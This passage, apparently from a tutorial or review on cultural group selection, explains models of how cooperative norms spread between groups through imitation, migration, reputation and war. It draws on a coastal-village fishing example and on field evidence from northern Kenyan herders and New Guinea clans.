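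Internalisers also helped groups keep cooperating for longer and, in the grid version, recover from long periods of defection. At a random moment in such a period, the chance that it would last more than 3,000 rounds was 33% without internalisers and 3% with them. This pattern did not appear in the version with paired contests, so the evidence that internalisers restart cooperation is weaker than the evidence that they increase the differences between groups.

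Punishers make group competition more effective by reducing what a free rider gains, and internalisers do so by widening the differences between groups. Both models depend on people learning mostly from those around them. Mixing between groups can undermine this, as in the tutorial's run where people looked outside their group more often. Cooperation withstood migration better when there were internalisers, and in the version with paired contests it did not decline as migration increased, probably because newcomers who follow the majority take on the habits of the group they join.

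## Spread by imitation and migration

In the simulation with punishers, cooperation fell when people looked outside their group more often. But the same contact can spread a norm between groups without war. A fisher who visits a richer village may take its fishing rule home. However, the fisher may not benefit from following it until others at home do too.

Boyd and Richerson modelled this problem in *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* (2002). Their example, as Collins (2012) describes it in *Boyd and Richerson’s group selection*, is drinking. Puritans disapprove of drinkers and tolerant people don't, and the two types annoy each other, so everyone in an isolated group tends to end up with the same attitude. Members of puritan groups drink less and do better on average. People occasionally observe someone in another group and are more likely to copy those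 who do better than themselves, a process called payoff-biased imitation.

The Cultural Evolution Society's *Coordination and norms* is a teaching version of the model. Adding 9 to all its payoffs fits it to the coast, and this makes no difference to who copies whom, because its copying rule depends only on differences in payoff:

| | Everyone else keeps the rule | Nobody else keeps the rule |
|---|---|---|
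| **Villager keeps the rule** | 12 | 9.5 |
| **Villager breaks the rule** | 11 | 10 |

In the earlier model, a free rider always earned 3 more than neighbours who kept the rule. In this one, because of fines or gossip, free riders earn more than rule-keepers only when less than a third of the village keeps the rule. Above a third, they earn less.

In each round, every villager observes one other person and copies them with a probability given by the Fermi rule with β = 1. Suppose 60% of one village and 10% of another follow the norm at the start. The norm takes over the first village and disappears from the second if villagers observe only their own village, or if 1% of observations are of outsiders. At 2%, it spreads through both. Solving the equations for very large villages, where chance plays no part, gives a threshold of about 2.4% for spreading to both.

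A village gains 2 from the rule, and 1 of that goes to everybody, including those who break it. This shared half doesn't affect the tipping point of one third, because people receive it whether they keep or break the rule, but it makes the village look richer to outsiders. Without it, the limit rises from 2.4% to 2.8%.

### Conditions and speed

Copying must be strong compared with mixing, or the villages blend before either norm can establish itself. Whether a norm spreads also depends on whom people observe. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale cooperation*, point out that a norm common in one group stays there when outsiders come from any group in a large population. On a coast of 100 villages where one has the rule and 6% of observations are of outsiders from anywhere, fewer than 0.1% of observations are of that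 village. If outsiders come only from the two neighbouring villages, the share rises to 3% in the villages beside the one with the rule, which is enough for the rule to take over there and then in the villages beyond.

The norm also has to become common in one group first. This can happen by chance in a small group. Boyd and colleagues also imagine a lakeside village where a change in the weather makes fishers, once low-status men in a small cooperative, the main providers of food. People who copy them for their fishing may also pick up their cooperative habits.

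Imitation can spread a norm faster or slower than group extinction does, depending on how often people compare themselves with others and how many of those comparisons are with neighbouring groups. Boyd and colleagues simulated 50 groups of 1,000 people in which a group without the norm had a 1.5% chance of dying out each year, roughly the rate recorded for tribal societies, and people from one surviving group then resettled its land. At that rate, a norm that starts in one group takes about 260 years to reach half of them. In the village model, if 6% of observations are of people in the two neighbouring villages, each village takes about 85 rounds to adopt the rule. The rule spreads in both directions and reaches half of 50 villages after roughly a thousand rounds, which is about 85 years if people compare themselves with somebody every month but a thousand years if they do so annually.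 If 20% of observations are of neighbours, the rule reaches half the villages in only about 200 rounds.

Imitation also lets people combine norms that arose in different places. A village can copy a fishing rule from one neighbour and a way of sharing boats from another, whereas conquest usually imposes all of the victor's customs.

Collins doubts that this is group selection and prefers the term "cultural group dynamics", because the norm spreads within the new group by benefiting the individuals who adopt it. Smith similarly classes copying as a decision made by individuals. The norm's spread is calculated the same way under either name, but the name matters when someone cites the model as evidence that people evolved to make sacrifices for their group, because no individual in the model makes a lasting sacrifice.

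### When rivalry hides the benefit

Raids can stop this process without changing anything about the norm. Suppose boats from elsewhere take the same amount from every villager in the adopting village. Keeping the rule still pays inside the village, and would pay next door, but the neighbours now see poorer people:

| Loss from raids | Earnings in the adopting village | Share of observations that must be of outsiders |
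|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 2.4% |
| 1 | 11 | 3.0% |
| 2 | 10 | 5.0% |
| 3 | 9 | the rule does not spread |

These figures come from solving the same equations for two very large villages. When the loss is 2, the villages earn the same, and the cooperative rule spreads only because the Fermi rule lets people copy someone no richer than themselves. If people copied only those who were clearly better off, it would stop spreading. When the loss is 3, looking outside more often makes the rule harder to sustain. If people look outside more than about 10% of the time, the adopting village copies its neighbours and gives up the rule.

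If the neighbours are the raiders and keep what they steal, a loss of 1 closes the gap between the villages as much as a loss of 2 to strangers would, because the neighbours gain what the village loses. The neighbours then see no advantage in the rule, although everyone would earn 12 if both villages adopted it and the raids stopped.

In peacetime, outsiders would see that a group with a cooperative norm is better off, but they might not see that the norm is the cause. *Coordination and norms* warns that a successful group has many customs and outsiders can't easily tell which one matters. For example, after the Second World War, some Pacific islanders built wooden control towers and performed military drills in the hope of American wealth. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* contrasts radio antennas, which other crews can see and copy, with good bookkeeping,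 which they can't. A practice that outsiders can't see can still spread if groups without it fail. Raids that impoverish adopters therefore do the most damage to norms that spread by being copied.

### Moving to richer groups

People can also move to a more successful group instead of copying it. In a second model (2009), Boyd and Richerson assumed that people tend to move to richer groups and that newcomers adopt local norms. If local learning is strong enough to keep the groups different, the norms that make a group attractive become the most common, but the other norms never disappear. If migration is stronger than local learning, the outcome also depends on the groups' initial sizes.

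*Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* explains that migration would wear away the differences between groups if newcomers kept their old norms. In the village model, a newcomer gains by keeping the rule if more than a third of the village already does. A village of 100 where everyone keeps the rule could therefore take in almost 200 people at once, and they would still gain by learning it. If more arrived, the newcomers' norms would replace the rule.

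Raids affect migration as they affect copying. If they take more than 2 from each villager, people have a reason to leave the adopting village. But people can move only if they have somewhere to go. *Re-examining balinese subaks through the lens of cultural multilevel selection*, on Bali's irrigation groups, finds little evidence that farmers moved towards more productive areas, and property rights may be part of the reason.

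Defeat in war can also produce migrants. In *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002) describe conflicts between clans in highland New Guinea after which the losing clan ceased to exist, but most of its members survived and joined other clans. Cultural differences between clans can persist if the refugees adopt local customs.

### Does copying favour helping or harming?

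People who migrate stop competing with those they leave behind, whereas people copied by outsiders stay home and keep competing for imitators there. Lehmann, Feldman and Foster (2008), in *Cultural Transmission Can Inhibit the Evolution of Altruistic Helping*, show that this difference can turn selection against helping. In their models, helping has a cost C to the helper and produces a benefit B shared by the other members of a group of N. In one model the payoffs affect how many children a person has, and in the other they affect how often others copy that person.

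With ordinary genetic inheritance, the cancellation effect keeps costly helping from spreading. When people copy successful individuals instead, competition inside the group is stronger still. A helper makes groupmates richer, and everyone is then more likely to copy the groupmates than the helper. Selection can even favour paying C to do a total of D in damage to the rest of the group, provided that

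$$\frac{C}{D} < \frac{1-m}{N(2-m)-(1-m)},$$

where m is the probability of looking outside the group. If m is 10%, the damage must be more than 20 times the cost in a group of 10 and more than 210 times the cost in a group of 100. Cutting a neighbour's net might meet the first condition, but few acts would meet the second. The result is a serious problem for theories of cooperation in small bands, but says little about harm in large societies.

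Lehmann and colleagues find that culture can work against helping, but that helping can spread in groups of any size when it affects the number of children and people often copy a local leader. If migration is 10% and groups are very large, the benefit of helping must exceed 17 times its cost when each person copies the leader half the time, but only 2.2 times when they do so 90% of the time.

In their reply, Boyd and colleagues argue that the two sides reach different conclusions because they assume different things. Lehmann and colleagues' helpers do worse than their groupmates in every group, whereas the norm in the 2002 model pays for itself once it is common. Lehmann and colleagues make the same point. They also find that, in finite groups, a norm of the 2002 kind can spread from rarity without first taking over a group. If copying is weak and the norm brings no wider benefit to the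 group, this happens when its tipping point is below

$$\frac{1}{Nm(2-m)-(1-m)}.$$

When 2% of observations are of outsiders, the upper limit on the tipping point is 34% in groups of 100 but only 2.6% in groups of 1,000. A fishing rule with a tipping point of one third would fall just under the limit in a village of 100.

The second disagreement is about the strength of copying. Boyd and colleagues simulated 500 groups of 100 people, half of them starting with one norm and half with the other. People made 2% of their observations outside their own group. With weak copying, about 20% of the variation in behaviour was between groups. With copying 50 times as strong, the figure was about 80%, and it stayed high when groups were much larger. Strong copying pulls each group back to its own norm. When copying is weak, differences between groups arise mainly by chance, which has less effect in large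 groups.

The strength of copying also affects punishment. A 2007 paper by Lehmann and coauthors suggested that punishment spread in the simulation with punishers only because people inherited punishing and cooperating together. Boyd and colleagues reran the simulation with people learning the two habits from different individuals. With strong copying, about 90% of people cooperated and 40% punished. With weak copying, about 30% cooperated and almost nobody punished.

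Boyd and colleagues argue that the evidence supports strong copying. In a Fijian village, researchers asked people whom they would consult about fishing, growing yams and medicinal plants. Based on the answers, the chance that two villagers would learn from the same person was 3% to 5%, too low for copying leaders to explain cultural differences between large populations. The border between Romance and Germanic languages has also stayed roughly where the Roman advance stopped, although people have crossed it for two millennia. These arguments are good for ethnic groups of thousands or millions but weaker for villages, where Boyd and colleagues accept that Lehmann's models may apply. In addition, the Fijian survey asked about practical knowledge, and people may learn moral norms from different sources.

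### Reputation rules that compete for members

Groups can also attract members through the way they judge people. Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin (2022), in *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment*, model a population in which everyone can repeatedly pay c to give someone else b. Members of a group share one view of everybody's reputation, but groups may disagree. In the contest between groups, people help those their own group considers good and refuse those it considers bad. They then compare payoffs with others and may switch groups. All the rules approve of helping a good person and disapprove of refusing one. They differ over people with a bad reputation:

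| Rule | Helping a bad person is | Refusing a bad person is |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | good | bad |
| Shunning | bad | bad |
| Simple Standing | good | good |
| Stern Judging | bad | good |

In most cases there is a critical share above which a group grows until it includes everybody. A group can win from a minority position if it would have the higher payoff when the two groups were the same size, which requires

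$$(b-c)(g_{11}-g_{22}) + (b+c)(g_{12}-g_{21}) > 0.$$

Here $g_{12}$ is the share of group 1 that group 2 considers good, and the other terms follow the same pattern. The first part compares cooperation inside the groups. The second part compares the help each group gives the other. Its weight is b + c because an unreturned favour lowers the helping group's payoff by c and raises the other's by b.

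Kessinger and colleagues find that Stern Judging competes best. Working through their equations for two groups of equal size, with errors in 2% of actions and judgements, suggests why. When a Stern Judging group competes with a Simple Standing group, each considers about 96% of its own members good. But the Simple Standing group considers 83% of Stern Judgers good, while the Stern Judgers consider only 75% of the other group good. The Stern Judgers' advantage is therefore that they receive more help from the other group than they give it. If the benefit of help is five times its cost, they take over from a starting share of about 36% or more.

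Shunning instead fails because a population that uses it considers only about a third of its own members good. Even refusing to help a bad person damages one's reputation. A Stern Judging group of the same size cooperates far more internally, and wins if the benefit of cooperation is more than about twice the cost. This probably helps explain why Kessinger and colleagues find that Stern Judging does even better when people deal mostly with their own group.

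Stern Judging succeeds against Simple Standing through a form of rivalry. Its followers withhold help from the other group, which makes that group poorer and so less attractive to join, much as raids do on the coast. A group can therefore gain members without being better at cooperating.

*Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* adds an environment that cooperation restores and selfishness degrades. Helping is costly when the environment is rich, and refusing to help is costly when it is depleted. In the richest environment, with a benefit twice the cost, people who help according to reputation must start above 53% of the population to win against people who never help. Halfway between the richest environment and the midpoint, they need only 27%, and in environments poorer than the midpoint they can spread from any share.

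When behaviour also changes the environment, the tipping point can disappear, so that cooperation becomes stable whatever share of people cooperate at first. Stricter rules then outcompete lenient ones that do well in a permanently poor environment. This is probably because cooperation restores a shared resource such as a fishery, which makes cheating profitable again, and lenient rules don't punish it. Whether a group's rule attracts members may therefore depend on whether people see it while the resource is depleted or after it recovers.

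### Institutions that spread by several routes at once

In the simulation by Zandee and colleagues, each consumer carries a coloured marker that can change through imitation. Groups are therefore not fixed, and a group can grow by gaining imitators as well as by having more offspring.

Consumers also differ in how they treat others. They may attack nobody, only neighbours with a different marker, or every neighbour. They may share their resource with everyone, with their own group or with nobody. They may also check how much others harvest and exclude those who take too much. These choices represent three principles that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom found in communities that had long managed shared resources: clear rules about who may use the resource, clear boundaries around it, and monitoring.

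With local resources, institutions that matched these principles became dominant through selection between groups. Boundaries also help restraint spread by imitation. If a group can keep outsiders from eating what it saves, its restrained harvesters grow heavier, and neighbours copy heavier individuals. If all groups share one stock, restraint cannot make a group visibly better off.

Zandee and colleagues describe the result as a question of scale. Groups can solve a problem if its costs and benefits fall within them, but competition between groups doesn't help if the problem extends beyond all of them. The split between selection within and between groups fits this account, but it doesn't show how much of the spread came from copying. A group's marker may become more common because others imitated the group, because the group had more offspring, or because it took the patches of neighbours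 who died in fights. Separating these routes would require running the model without copying between groups.

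## Rivalry that favours cooperation inside groups and hostility outside

In the simulation by Zandee and colleagues, selection acted on whether consumers attacked outsiders as well as on how much they harvested. For the coastal villages, the rivalry losses have so far been fixed numbers. But if villages that raid outlast villages that don't, raiding spreads and the entries of the interaction matrix change. Competition between groups could therefore favour restraint in fishing, courage in battle, generosity towards outsiders or some mixture.

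### Why altruism and hostility can spread together

Parochial altruism combines costly help to one's own group with hostility to other groups. Each half looks like a losing trait. Helpers bear costs that others in the group avoid, and hostile people miss out on trade and allies. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, showed how war could spread the two together. In their model, people inherit altruism and hostility separately, which gives four types:

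| | Hostile to outsiders | Tolerant of outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| **Altruist** | Contributes to the group and fights, but gains nothing from outsiders | Contributes and gains from outsiders, but does not fight |
| **Non-altruist** | Does not contribute or fight, and gains nothing from outsiders | Gains from outsiders, but does not contribute or fight |

An altruist gives up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which the group shares equally. Once a generation, groups of 26 meet in pairs. The chance of a peaceful meeting is the fraction of tolerant members in one group multiplied by the fraction in the other, so two groups that are each 85% tolerant have a 28% chance of a hostile meeting. In a peaceful meeting, each tolerant person gains 0.001 from every tolerant member of the other group.

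In Choi and Bowles's (2007) *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, the chance that a hostile meeting leads to war equals the gap between the two groups' shares of parochial altruists. If one group has 50% and the other 30%, war breaks out 20% of the time. The first group wins with probability 0.6, and otherwise the war ends in a draw. Either way, 14% of the fighters on both sides die. If the first group wins, half of the remaining losers die, and children of the winners take the places of the dead. At the end of each generation, a quarter of every group migrates.

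Neither altruism nor hostility to outsiders can spread alone. Tolerant altruists make their group richer, but the number of people in a group is fixed, so a rich group leaves no more children than a poor one. Each altruist also earns about 0.009 less than they would by giving nothing. Hostile non-altruists provoke conflicts but do not fight in them. Only people with both traits win wars, and war is the only way for a group to expand.

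In Choi and Bowles's model, even parochial altruists would have more children if they switched to another type. They spread because evenly matched groups rarely go to war, so most of the wars their groups fight are against groups with fewer fighters. On the coast, contests between two villages of the same type took time but didn't change x. Choi and Bowles's rule for starting wars prevents nearly all such contests.

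Choi and Bowles's simulated population started with only tolerant non-altruists, ran for 50,000 generations, and spent most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 4% of people were parochial altruists and 24% of meetings were hostile. In the warlike state, two thirds of people were parochial altruists and three quarters of meetings were hostile. A shift between the states could take fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. War killed 3.6% of the population per generation in the warlike state, less than a third of the rate that Choi and Bowles cite for early humans, so the result does not depend on implausibly high death rates. Larger groups and more migration reduced parochial altruism because they made groups more alike.

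The model uses one trait for both contributing to the group and being willing to die for it, so it gives less support to the idea that war spreads cooperation in general. *Ancestral War and the Evolutionary Origins of "Heroism"*, by Smirnov, Arrow and colleagues, separated the two. In their simulations, war selected strongly for risking one's life in battle but only weakly for a general tendency to help the group. On the coast, war would therefore favour crews who fight bravely more than villagers who limit their catch.

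*Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* (Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues, 2025) reports a second objection, which is that most scholars now find the genetic version of the model implausible. The study tested a version in which people's preferences change through experience. Participants divided money between themselves and a member of their own group, and between a member of their own group and an outsider. Both choices helped to predict how much rival German football fans, and supporters of the two main US parties, would pay to benefit their own side at the other's expense.

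Conflict had only some of the predicted effects. Among 111 Nyangatom people in Ethiopia, those living near a violent border were more generous to their own group than those living inland, but no more biased against a hostile neighbouring group. Among 236 Americans, bias was slightly stronger in the conflicts they considered most intense, but generosity did not differ. People can thus be hostile to one group and tolerant of another, which Choi and Bowles's single trait for hostility does not allow.

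### Repeated dealings and group competition

Cooperation inside groups might not require war. People who will meet again have a reason to help each other, since help can be returned later. In *Super-additive cooperation*, Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) simulated repeated interaction, group competition, and the two combined, in populations of 40 groups of 24 people.

Their simulated people play a game in pairs. Each player has one unit. The first hands over any part of it, and the amount doubles on the way to the second, who then does the same in return. If both hand over everything, each ends with 2, and if neither hands over anything, each keeps 1. A strategy consists of an opening transfer and a rule for responding to the partner's last transfer. These four examples show the main types of rule:

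| Strategy | Gives after receiving nothing | Gives after receiving everything |
|---|---|---|
| Strict escalator | 0.2 | 1 |
| Lenient escalator | 0.8 | 1 |
| Ambiguous reciprocator | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| De-escalator | 0 | 0.8 |

Suppose the responses to other amounts lie on a straight line between these two values, and the same pair plays many rounds. Strict and lenient escalators soon give everything, whichever kind they are paired with, and earn 2 per round. Selection therefore favours neither kind over the other, and the lenient kind may become common by chance. An ambiguous reciprocator earns 1.74 against strict escalators but 2.20 against lenient ones, so it spreads once lenient escalators are common. Ambiguous reciprocators earn 1.50 from each other, but a de-escalator earns 1.53 from them, so de-escalators then take over and end up giving each other nothing.

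In simulations by Efferson and colleagues, cooperation lasted when they allowed only rules that escalate or de-escalate throughout. When they also allowed ambiguous rules, cooperation often appeared but never lasted. Playing 1,000 rounds instead of 100 made almost no difference, and quadrupling the transfers instead of doubling them left cooperation very low. Leaving out ambiguous rules would be arbitrary, because a single mutation in how an escalator responds to a full transfer makes its rule ambiguous.

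In the simulations of group competition alone, people played once with a member of their own group and once with a member of another group. The two groups might then compete, and the richer one was more likely to win. Cooperation inside groups evolved only if three conditions held together:

- Eight of a group's 24 members migrated each generation, and not 16.
- Wealth had a very strong effect on which group won.
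- People migrated before they played, and not between playing and competing.

The last condition matters because migrants take their earnings with them. If people leave after a profitable season, a cooperative group enters the contest not much richer than its rival. Groups also quickly became alike, which left few differences for competition to select on. When groups never moved, the cancellation effect weakened selection further, because winners tended to compete against copies of themselves.

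When repeated interactions and group competition were combined, cooperation evolved under many conditions in which neither mechanism produced it alone, and it often far exceeded the sum of their separate effects. Repeated interactions make cooperation advantageous once it is common, but chance can then erode it. Group competition only has to stop this erosion, which is much easier than creating cooperation from nothing. Only 4% to 7% of the variation in strategies was between groups. The combination could still fail, for example when 16 of 24 people migrated after playing but before the groups competed.

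The fishing rule may work in the same way. In the version with fines and gossip, individual villagers benefit from keeping the rule once a third of the village does. The arrangement then nearly sustains itself, so even small differences between villages may be enough for rivalry to preserve it.

The simulated people treated outsiders differently, opening with low transfers and de-escalating. Dealings with outsiders had little effect on how many children people had, so selection on this behaviour was weak, and the response to a generous outsider drifted to a middling level. Unlike the fighters in Choi and Bowles's model, these people gained nothing from hostility itself. They were cold to outsiders because being generous to them brought little benefit.

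### The experiment in Papua New Guinea

Efferson and colleagues then ran the game with members of the Ngenika and Perepka groups in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea. The two groups lived about 30 km apart, and nobody remembered any hostilities between them. Each player received five kina, about half of a high daily wage for a labourer. The first player sent between zero and five kina. Before learning how much the first player had sent, the second player decided how much to return for each of the six possible amounts. The experimenter doubled the transfers in both directions. Players knew their partner's group but not who the partner was, and each pair played once.

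The 36 first players with a partner from their own group sent much more than the 37 with a partner from the other group. Second players tended to return more than they had received from a partner in their own group, and less than they had received from an outsider. Only the simulations that combined repeated dealings with group competition reliably predicted this pattern. Simulations with either one alone predicted low transfers and de-escalation with everyone.

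The match between the simulations and the experiment is impressive because both used the same game. But the experiment involved about 140 people in two groups, and a norm of favouring one's own people, learned in childhood, would produce the same transfers whatever its origin. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people treat insiders and outsiders than of how that behaviour arose.

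### When groups play a prisoner's dilemma

Generosity to outsiders is harder to explain than generosity within a group, because the group that makes the sacrifice must also compete with other groups. In *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models*, cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma between groups disappears when any group can meet any other.

It can survive if the groups stand in a ring and each plays only with its two neighbours. Full cooperation costs a group 1 and gives each neighbour 1.25. Suppose a row of fully cooperative groups borders a row of groups that never cooperate:

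| Group | Its neighbours | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator inside the row | Two cooperators | 1.5 |
| Cooperator at the edge | One of each | 0.25 |
| Defector at the edge | One of each | 1.25 |
| Defector further away | Two defectors | 0 |

The row of cooperators grows if a randomly chosen group splits in two and one half replaces the poorer of its two neighbours, even though the defector at the edge does better than the cooperator beside it. When the cooperator at the edge splits, its neighbours have 1.5 and 1.25, so it replaces the defector. When the defector at the edge splits, its neighbours have 0.25 and 0, so it replaces another defector.

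If richer groups split more often and replace a random neighbour, the defector at the edge of the row splits more often than the cooperator beside it, so the row of cooperators shrinks. The richest cooperators are inside the row, where they can replace only each other. With two neighbours per group, this arithmetic favours cooperation only if the benefit is more than twice the cost and the row has at least three cooperators.

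The simulations, with 1,000 groups of about 100 people, gave corresponding results:

| Which group splits or dies | Which neighbour is involved | Does cooperation last? |
|---|---|---|
| Richer groups split | They replace a random neighbour | No, even without selection inside groups |
| Richer or random groups split | They replace their poorest neighbour | Yes |
| Poorer or random groups die | Their richest neighbour fills the gap | Yes, at a somewhat lower level |
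| Poorer groups die | A random neighbour fills the gap | No |

Cooperation lasted only when payoffs decided the outcome of competition between neighbouring groups. Choosing the first group by its payoff wasn't necessary for cooperation and often harmed it, because this tended to pick groups surrounded by others like themselves. It helped moderately when free riding spread fast inside groups and groups split into similar halves. On a square grid where each group had four neighbours, with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 4.5, average cooperation reached 51% to 59%, depending on the strength of selection inside groups.

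Akdeniz and van Veelen found that local competition makes cooperation harder. In their model, cooperation helps only the cooperator's own group, so groups gain nothing from cooperative neighbours and lose by having to compete with them. The ring gives a different result because cooperative groups also help their neighbours, and clustering directs that help to other cooperators.

### Peace between neighbours, war on newcomers

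Neighbouring groups become alike when people do not move far. *The evolution of intergroup cooperation* (Rodrigues, Barker and Robinson, 2023) models how this affects relations between them. Three groups share a patch of land, each made up of either residents born there or newcomers. Two of the groups can join forces to destroy the third, which gives their children more room, but if the attack fails, both attacking groups die. Residents have a home advantage, so when a patch contains both kinds of group, the target is always a group of newcomers.

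Let V be a person's expected contribution to later generations if nobody attacks, V′ the figure once the third group is gone, and q the chance of success. In groups of n people, selection favours attacking when

$$\big[1 + (n-1)\,r_{\text{own}} + n\,r_{\text{ally}}\big]\,(qV' - V) > n\,r_{\text{victim}}\,V.$$

The left side sums the gains to the attacker, its group and the allied group, each weighted by relatedness to the attacker. The right side is the victims' loss, weighted the same way. For groups of two, with V = 1, V′ = 1.5 and a relatedness of 0.25 within and between the attacking groups, selection favours attacking unrelated newcomers if attacks succeed more than 67% of the time. If the victims are also related to the attackers by 0.25, the required success rate rises to 86%. Residents therefore tend to tolerate each other and attack newcomers, even if nobody can recognise kin.

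When victory brings more room for children, cooperation inside groups and hostility outside evolve together most easily if few people travel far. But if almost nobody does, newcomers stop arriving and the alliance loses its purpose, so Rodrigues and colleagues conclude that such cooperation may undermine itself. If victory instead allows the winners to have more children, the effect of travel reverses and long-distance movement favours attacks, because children who stayed would compete with their relatives.

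One group may even sacrifice itself so that its ally survives. This evolves most easily when individuals move moderately often between neighbouring groups, which makes the groups closely related. The model applies less directly to people than to ants or bonobos, since early human groups included many non-relatives and drew members from long distances. Copying each other's customs could also make villages similar, but the model does not include copying.

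### When a norm can cover outsiders

Tolerance that depends on a common enemy still involves hostility toward that enemy. Suppose instead that all villages keep the fishing rule, but some also help any other village after a storm while the rest help only their own people. Helping lowers each helper's payoff by c and raises each recipient's by b. If villages interact at random, both kinds receive the same outside help, so people in the villages that help others end up c worse off, however large b is. Rivalry then favours villages that help only their own people.

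Let r measure how much more often generous villages deal with each other than chance would produce, from 0 to 1. A generous village then receives rb more outside help than the others, and generosity pays when

$$rb > c.$$

If the benefit is 2.5 and the cost is 1, r must exceed 0.4. Even then, the extra earnings spread the norm only if generous villages replace or win over less generous ones. The earnings don't help the norm spread if generous villages mostly replace each other, as the richest cooperators did in the ring.

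Reputation can have the same effect as distance. If generous villages make up a share x of the villages on the coast and help only those that also help outsiders, each loses cx and gains bx. They benefit overall whenever b exceeds c, wherever they are, provided that villages know how others treat strangers.

*Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation* (Masuda, 2012) models such judgements among people who know outsiders only by their group's reputation. Helping only insiders and helping everyone were both stable, but under different norms. Favouring insiders can survive if people apply a double standard, for example by condemning a refusal to help a reputable insider but excusing a refusal to help a reputable outsider. When everyone had to judge both cases by the same norm, helping everyone was the only behaviour that survived. The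 model has no competition between groups, so it shows which norms can last once everyone holds them, but not how a few villages could spread one.

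## Evidence from human societies and experiments

According to *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine*, evidence for cultural group selection must show that groups differ in their customs and that some customs spread between groups faster than others. Researchers rarely see a custom spread outside the laboratory, so most field studies measure the differences between groups, or the competition between them, and infer the rest.

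### Herders in northern Kenya

The Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana herd cattle, camels, sheep and goats on neighbouring dry grasslands in northern Kenya. They sometimes agree to share wells and pasture, and sometimes raid each other's herds. In one Turkana area, cattle raiding causes half of all deaths among adult men.

Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, used these peoples to test how far norms of cooperation reach. If competition between groups shapes such norms, people should feel most obliged to help those who share their culture, because selection between groups needs cultural differences to act on. Handley and Mathew asked 759 people from nine clans whether they agreed with 49 statements about raiding, crime, family life, cooperation and customs that mark a group's identity. From the answers they calculated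 $F_{ST}$, the share of variation that lies between groups. If 70% of one group and 30% of another agree with a statement, and the samples are equal in size, then

$$F_{ST} = \frac{(0.7-0.5)^2}{0.5 \times 0.5} = 0.16.$$

The average over all 49 statements ranged from 0.002 to 0.058 between clans or territorial sections of the same people, and from 0.087 to 0.215 between different peoples.

Nearly all the participants also judged 16 short stories in which someone could help or harm a stranger, for example by sharing a well or stealing livestock. For some participants the stranger came from the character's own clan, and for others from another clan or another people. Participants endorsed cooperation less often when the character's group and the stranger's group differed more. In Handley and Mathew's regression, a rise in $F_{ST}$ from 0.05 to 0.15 nearly halves the probability that a person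 endorses the cooperative act. Differences over raiding predicted endorsement better than differences over any other subject.

Geographical distance had no significant effect of its own, but its correlation with $F_{ST}$ was 0.93, which makes their effects hard to separate. Ross and Atkinson warned in 2016 that customs that change gradually over distance can look like sharp differences between groups, and that such gradual change would leave less scope for group selection. Handley and Mathew reply that differences over raiding were less correlated with distance (0.63) and still predicted cooperation best.

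A larger problem is that the regression contains few distinct values of $F_{ST}$. It assigns the same value, the average over all six pairs of ethnic groups, to everyone who read about a stranger from an unspecified other ethnic group. The study is therefore good evidence that the obligation to help declines at the ethnic border, but much weaker evidence that it declines steadily as cultures diverge. The Rendille also answered stories about the Samburu, and they endorsed helping Samburu more often than helping other Rendille clans, although they have more in common with those clans. Handley and Mathew suggest that the Rendille, who are less numerous and militarily weaker, need the friendship of the Samburu, and that Rendille elders may have agreed on the norm through discussion.

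$F_{ST}$ corresponds to the relatedness $r_0$ in the conditions that Akdeniz and van Veelen derived. Under global competition, their formula implies that selection between these peoples would favour costly help only if its benefit were about 4 to 10 times its cost. For selection between clans, the benefit would have to be more than 16 times the cost. The required ratio would be higher if the herders compete mainly with their neighbours, as they seem to. Handley and Mathew did not measure what any group loses to its rivals, and they recorded what people consider right, which may differ from how people act.

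### Clan extinction in New Guinea

The speed of group selection depends on how often groups replace one another. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995), in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, estimated this from ethnographers' accounts of warfare in New Guinea. According to Turchin's summary of their figures in *The New Guinea Puzzle*, 18% of Mae Enga clans died out in a 25-year generation, usually by scattering after a defeat. Across ethnic groups, the rate ranged from 1.6% to 31.3%, with a median of 16.7%. A later review, *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective*, gives a rate of 10%.

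These rates give a rough idea of how long a norm would need to spread. If, as in the simulation by Boyd and colleagues, only clans without the norm die out and people from a surviving clan resettle their land, then at a yearly extinction rate of e,

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = e\,x(1-x),$$

and a norm that starts in one of 50 clans reaches half of them after ln(49)/e years:

| Clans dying out per generation | Years until half the clans have the norm |
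|---|---|
| 1.6% (lowest) | about 6,000 |
| 10% (the later review) | about 920 |
| 16.7% (median) | about 530 |
| 31.3% (highest) | about 260 |

The median agrees with the estimate of more than 500 years that Smith takes from Soltis and colleagues. Boyd and colleagues assumed a rate of 1.5% a year, which is the top of the New Guinea range. These times are also optimistic, since a norm that only halved a clan's risk of dying out would take twice as long to spread.

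As Richerson and colleagues acknowledge, the New Guinea records contain little information about how customs differed between the surviving and defeated clans. The records therefore show how often groups replaced one another, but not whether the replacements made any norm more or less common among groups. The evidence about customs is better for the Nuer and Dinka, cattle herders in southern Sudan. Nuer customs about bridewealth, the payment that a groom's family makes to the bride's, helped them maintain larger tribes, which could field larger forces. In the 19th and early 20th centuries the Nuer expanded rapidly at the expense of the Dinka, many of whom joined Nuer tribes.

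Turchin argues that New Guinea's wars, though violent, produced little cultural group selection. By one estimate, 35% of Mae Enga men died of causes related to war, but the clans that fought belonged to the same ethnic group and so shared most of their culture. Peoples with different cultures seldom displaced each other, and more than 1,000 languages survive on the island. Turchin attributes this to the mountains and forests, which kept war local.

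This is the best field example of contests that change nothing, like those between two villages without the fishing rule. But it is inferred from the number of languages, and nobody has counted which contests were between clans with different norms. New Guinea's lack of large states, which Turchin set out to explain, may also have other causes. Readers of the essay pointed to the island's small population and to its root crops, which are harder than grain for a ruler to store and tax.

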